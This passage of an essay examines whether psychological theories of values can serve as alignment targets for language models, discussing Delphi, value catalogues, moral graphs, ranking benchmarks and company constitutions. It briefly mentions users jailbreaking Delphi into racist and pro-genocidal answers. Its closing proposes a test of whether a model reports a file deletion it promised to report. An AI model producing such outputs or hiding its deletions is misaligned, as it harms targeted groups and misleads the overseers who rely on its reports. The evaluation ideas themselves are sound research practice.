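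The argument is correct, but it defends only developers who take nothing from the theory except its vocabulary, and most developers take more.

### A checklist, coordinates or a justification

The least demanding way to use a theory is as a checklist of topics to cover in rules or tests. Moral foundations theory includes purity, so a team working from it will remember to test how the model discusses funerals and food taboos, which a secular team might forget. If purity turns out not to be a separate foundation, the tests are still useful, because people still ask about funerals. If loyalty and authority are one construct, some of the team's tests are redundant. A missing topic is a more serious problem, but anyone who notices the omission can add the topic, as long as nobody treats the list as complete.

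The distance reward in Value FULCRA uses the theory as a set of coordinates. Each answer gets a position, and training moves the model's answers towards a target position. A false theory does harm here, because the reward counts a value twice if the theory lists it twice and ignores any value the theory leaves out.

Even a true theory wouldn't tell a developer how much of one value to give up for another. The developer needs to know this to choose between an answer that favors security and one that favors self-direction. Schwartz's circle places the two in conflict, but it doesn't specify how much security is worth giving up for a little more self-direction. A reward that trades them one for one uses a rate that the developer picked, perhaps without noticing.

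Developers could keep the coordinates without accepting the theory behind them. Statisticians compile a consumer price index by choosing a basket of goods and publishing the weights, without assuming that the prices of bread and rent reflect one hidden quantity. A developer could likewise define a benevolence score that gives equal weight to how well an answer serves the user and how well it protects everyone else. The two parts needn't correlate, but people must be able to label them reliably. The developer would also have to defend the weights, and couldn't cite Schwartz's surveys in support.

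A theory can also serve as the reason for calling a target "human values". Yao and colleagues use Schwartz's theory this way when they present its ten values as universal. This justification requires that people everywhere hold those values. It also requires a separate argument that a model should act on whatever values people hold, which the theory doesn't provide even if it is true. Schwartz's list includes power, for example, which few developers would want a chatbot to pursue, and they would need a reason from outside the theory to leave it out.

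So a false theory can still be a good checklist. The developer can use its coordinates only if they redefine and defend them, and they can't use the theory to justify the target.

### How Delphi's descriptions became prescriptions

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, is an example of a description of people's morals turning into instructions. A user typed in a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returned a judgement ("it's bad"). The developers had trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly made by educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched 92.8% of judgements it had not seen in training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4.

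Delphi's developers called it descriptive because it was supposed to rest on facts about people's beliefs. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) distinguishes "people think abandoning babies is bad", which states such a fact, from "abandoning babies is bad", which is about how to behave. Delphi's answers, however, left out the words "people think". In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) reply that any system that outputs moral judgements is normative, meaning that it sets standards for conduct, whatever its developers intended.

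The wording alone seems a weak reason to call Delphi normative. A forecaster who announces rain also leaves out "according to my model", and nobody is misled. How Delphi's answers are used matters more. Jiang and colleagues report that other researchers used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions, and that they used it themselves to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories. Once a score decides what an agent does, a prediction of what crowdworkers would say becomes a rule. The labels in Value FULCRA also become rules when a developer turns them into a reward.

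Talat and colleagues have a better argument against averaging moral judgements. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be close to the truth because the ox has a weight that somebody can check, but moral questions have no equivalent measurement. Discrimination against Roma people has majority support in some parts of Europe, and a model trained on local judgements could learn it. Averaging also mixes different kinds of judgement. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee as a Mormon and to drinking coffee while pregnant, although one is a religious rule and the other is health advice.

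Users soon got Delphi to produce racist and pro-genocidal answers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi's website added a disclaimer within days, and then terms and conditions with three boxes to tick. Talat and colleagues quote the disclaimer as "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans." The disclaimer may stop a person from taking the advice, but it won't stop a program that uses the score.

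#### A descriptive model with a normative test

A bias test by Delphi's developers shows how hard it is to separate description from prescription. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output contradicted 1.3% of about 8,000 statements, and they counted every contradiction as bias. When they changed the wording to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%.

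Delphi's developers take the drop as a sign that it had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. But some of the original statements are factually false. Delphi disagreed with more statements about people from North Korea than about most other nationalities, and North Koreans do lack many of these rights in practice. A descriptive model could fail this test by being accurate. The developers were judging a description by what ought to be true, which is reasonable only if they expected people to use Delphi as a guide.

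Jiang and colleagues' fixes for Delphi also do more than describe people's moral judgements. They collected extra judgements on questions that Delphi had got wrong, many of them about social justice, and the error rate on the original wording fell to 0.7%. Another version added ten moral rules inspired by Bernard Gert's list. They cite John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in many people's judgements, and later argued that principles of justice must also correct those judgements. Using principles to correct judgements is defensible, but somebody has to choose the principles.

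Delphi was built without a psychological theory, but it too had the problem of narrow samples. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave it an adapted version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty, roughly what one would expect from young, liberal North Americans. The evidence is limited, because Delphi at first agreed with every statement. To find any differences, Fraser and colleagues had to add milder opposites, such as "Sometimes I can be ashamed of my country's history", and count how often Delphi rejected them. Still, a model trained on examples has some moral profile, and the people who label the examples influence that profile whether or not they use a theory.

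Talat and colleagues would prefer developers to stop building such systems. They compare safe technology to a seat belt, which doesn't need to understand ethics to protect people. The comparison suits a program that sorts parcels, but not a chatbot that people ask whether to put down a dog that has bitten a child. Either an answer or a refusal might affect what they do.

### When a disputed theory was already in products

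Companies have built products on a disputed psychological theory before. Many programs meant to read emotions from faces relied on the view that a few basic emotions, such as anger and fear, each have their own facial expression, which is the same for people everywhere. Researchers collected photographs, labelled them "angry" or "afraid", and trained classifiers to reproduce the labels. Companies sold these classifiers for uses such as screening job applicants.

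*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people scowled when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time. They also scowled when they weren't angry, for example when concentrating. Expressions varied between cultures and situations. A scowl is therefore poor evidence that a particular person is angry, and a classifier can label scowls perfectly without detecting anger.

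Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw emotion recognition from its Face service, citing the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups of people, and privacy. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats most other emotion recognition as high-risk. Its preamble lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability among the main shortcomings of these systems. These are close to the criteria in Barrett's review.

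In emotion recognition, high accuracy against labels hid a weakness because the labels came from the same theory as the product. A value evaluator that agrees with its labellers could have the same weakness. Psychologists had also disputed the theory long before Microsoft's decision, so developers can't count on the market to reveal such a weakness in time.

Other parts of the comparison fail. Unlike a target for a chatbot's conduct, an emotion classifier's output is a factual claim about a person, who may lose a job if it is wrong. The most similar risk arises when a system infers a user's values, say from old messages, and then adapts its advice. The EU ban doesn't cover this because it concerns emotions.

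The Act wasn't based only on the science. Its preamble also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, and how intrusive the systems are, so weak evidence mattered most where people couldn't easily refuse. An exception for medical and safety uses would make little sense if the legislators had thought that emotion recognition never worked.

### Catalogues of observed values

Developers who don't want to rely on a psychological theory have several alternatives, each of which can serve some of the same purposes. To replace the theory's checklist of values, they can look at which values come up when people use a chatbot.

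In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for more than facts. A Claude model then read each conversation and named the values in Claude's replies, without a fixed list to choose from. For example, if a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

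This produced 3,307 values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%, while three-quarters of the values each made up less than 0.04% of the total. Many values depended on the subject, so "healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

Huang and colleagues found an apparent equivalent for each of Schwartz's values, which supports using his theory as a checklist. But such a checklist would miss some values in their catalogue. More than half of the catalogue's labels were practical or epistemic (about knowledge and reasoning), and few of the human frameworks they examined had values like "logical coherence". The catalogue also includes accuracy, the value missing from the earlier example about herbal tea.

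The catalogue still depends on assumptions. Huang and colleagues grouped the values into five broad categories with k-means, a method that returns as many groups as the researcher requests, and edited the category names by hand. The number five was therefore a choice, and it has less support than Schwartz's ten. Claude also labelled its own replies, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be predisposed to detect helpfulness. Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels, but they may have deferred to Claude's suggestions, a problem that Value FULCRA's labels share.

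The estimate of how often people express values to a chatbot also depends on how a researcher phrases the instructions. With one prompt, Claude found human values in about 45% of the conversations. With another, which asked how Claude had responded to the user's values, it found them in 64%. Some of the gap probably arises because the first prompt asked only for values that users had stated explicitly.

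A catalogue of the values a model expresses is a poor target, because training the model to match the catalogue would teach it to keep behaving as it already does, including in the rare conversations labelled "dominance" or "amorality". Huang and colleagues used such labels to find possible jailbreaks, which they passed to Anthropic's safety teams. They could do that only because they already had a view about which values were bad.

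### Asking people directly

Direct elicitation justifies a target by asking people for their values instead of relying on a theory. If a target is to count as people's values, perhaps people should supply it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. They chose three divisive questions for a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

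They reject one-word values, such as moral psychologists' notion of purity, because they think most are too vague for anyone to tell whether a model's answer fits them. They start instead from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that a value is a criterion that people use in choosing and that matters for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open for practical reasons, but may want a place that allows for intimacy because of what they care about.

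A chatbot interviews each participant about what they would pay attention to, then writes a "values card" listing those things. For the question about abortion, one participant's criterion was whether the answer encourages the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and another's was whether it helps her find people with more life experience to consult. Other participants then see two cards and judge which is wiser for that question. Each judgement becomes an arrow from one card to another in a "moral graph". A developer would look for cards that many arrows point to.

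This avoids the averaging that Talat and colleagues object to, because a card that few people wrote can rank highest if others judge it wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues report that cards from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if others didn't judge their own value the wisest.

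That is good evidence that people accept the process, at least in the United States, but weaker evidence that the cards describe what guides their choices. The method assumes that people can report what they attend to, and Li describes a long line of research on gaps between what people say they prefer and what they do. Also, a chatbot writes the cards, and people may approve of a description of themselves because it is attractive. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* reports that 71% of participants in an early trial funded by OpenAI said the process clarified their thinking. That may be a benefit, but it also suggests that the interview changes the values it is meant to record.

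Klingefjord and colleagues still rely on theory, but from a different source. They draw on Taylor, on the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of how values fit together, and on models that treat choice as a series of small decisions. Nobody has tested whether values cards stay the same when a different chatbot conducts the interview. The 2024 paper also leaves training to future work, so it doesn't show that a moral graph improves a model's answers.

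### Ranking under one procedure

Replacing the coordinates is harder. A model can rate every attractive value highly on a questionnaire, but ranking statements forces it to place some below others.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people from 22 countries sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with only eight in the highest. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the same statements, and a program used the rankings to place the statements in the same columns. Each model produced ten rankings at each of two randomness settings.

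The people fell into three groups according to their priorities, which Zheng and colleagues named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. They used these groups to place the statements on a map, then compared that map with one for each model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, no model scored above 0.38.

However, this comparison probably doesn't measure how models organize values, because it tends to give higher scores to less consistent models. The human map comes from differences between people, while a model's map comes from differences between its own repeated rankings, which are mostly noise. In the lower-randomness setting, the nine models with a usable map tended to match people better the less consistent they were, with a rank correlation of −0.75. GPT-5.1 had the least consistent rankings (an average correlation of 0.47 between runs) and the best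 match (0.37). Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly consistent and scored 0.07. Two Qwen models gave identical rankings every time, so Zheng and colleagues couldn't make maps for them.

A simpler comparison avoids this flaw. Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average ranking with the nearest of the three human profiles, and the median correlation was only 0.14. Models may have different priorities from people, but the task may also contribute to the low correlation. A model has to output 140 identification codes in order, and one that copied the order of the list would look perfectly stable. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, the average rankings from the two versions correlated at just 0.10 in the lower-randomness setting.

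The statements came from Schwartz's refined theory, with extra labels from moral foundations theory and morality-as-cooperation. Ranking therefore changes how people and models answer, but Schwartz's theory still determines what they are asked. Ranking also assumes that a fixed order of priorities exists, although a person may reasonably put honesty first in a laboratory and tact first at a funeral. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether the rankings predict behaviour. For now, this method is no better a source of coordinates than the questionnaires.

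### Principles written by companies

The leading AI companies mostly write down how a model should behave and why, instead of defining the alignment target as a set of coordinates. They then train the model on that document or on judgements based on it.

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the much longer version of January 2026, Anthropic explains its reasoning and asks Claude to weigh considerations such as privacy, autonomy, fair treatment and animal welfare. Anthropic doesn't take these from moral foundations theory or Schwartz's theory of basic values. It writes that it generally uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense.

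On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Care shares its name with a moral foundation, and human agency resembles Schwartz's value of self-direction. But faithfulness, which OpenAI treats as the basis for the rest, has no counterpart in either theory, because neither describes what an assistant owes the person using it. OpenAI says it made the revision because more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, which is a claim about models rather than about how human values are organized.

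Neither document appears to rest on a psychological theory of values, so a failed replication of the kind described earlier would not undermine either. But both rely on other empirical claims. In its constitution, for instance, Anthropic assumes that training on narrow behaviour often changes a model's broader character, which is one reason it prefers explanations to rigid rules. If that assumption is wrong, the document could be admirable and still fail to produce the intended conduct.

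Written principles also need a justification. Klingefjord and colleagues object that constitutions tend to be vague and don't settle which principle takes priority in a given case. They quote a principle from an earlier public consultation, "The AI should always do the right thing", which is hard to dispute but gives no guidance. This objection applies less to documents that give reasons and an order of priority. Their other objection, that a small number of employees decide, still holds. Readers of a written document can at least see whose judgement it reflects, whereas a developer who cites a universal theory of values may hide who made the decision.

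Companies could combine these methods, using a catalogue to find gaps in their principles and interviews to check whether people accept those principles. They would still lack a well-tested numerical scale for trading one value off against another. It isn't clear that they need one, since a written rule can settle a conflict case by case without putting a number on either value.

### Checks before and after training

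Developers who want to use a psychological theory can start by listing the specific findings they depend on. Researchers can retest whether people who score high on universalism act more generously towards strangers, for example, but the claim that "Schwartz's theory is valid" is too broad to check.

They can then look for replications in the atlas run by FORRT, a network of researchers who promote open and reproducible science. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* lets anyone search by title, author or identifier. It covers more than 4,700 findings and shows each recorded attempt, its outcome and the source passage for that outcome. For example, the entry for a 1987 study of people's fondness for the letters in their own names lists one successful replication from 2020.

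FORRT warns that its coverage is incomplete and that an entry is not a verdict on a paper. If a finding has no entry, its status is unknown. A developer also needs studies of factor structure and measurement invariance, preferably by people who didn't design the questionnaire.

After training, developers can rescore their models' answers under a rival theory. Suppose model A beats model B on Schwartz's benevolence. Evaluators who don't know which model wrote which answer could then score both sets for Curry's forms of cooperation, such as helping family and returning favours. If B now wins, the claim that A is kinder depends on the choice of theory. If A wins again, the result is more credible, unless both evaluations used a labeller that simply likes A's style. Rescoring takes far less work than training new models on different lists of values.

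The most important check is an outcome that nobody has to translate into values, but such checks seem uncommon. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. A model can pass these tests by predicting what people would say, as Delphi did.

A team that wants to train dependability could instead give the model long tasks in which it promises early on to report any file it deletes. Later, the task gives it a reason to delete one, and a program counts how often the model reports the deletion. Before training, the team should decide how much improvement it expects, and it should also measure something that might get worse, such as accuracy. If the dependability score rises but the model doesn't report deletions more often, the training hasn't made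 it more dependable in practice.
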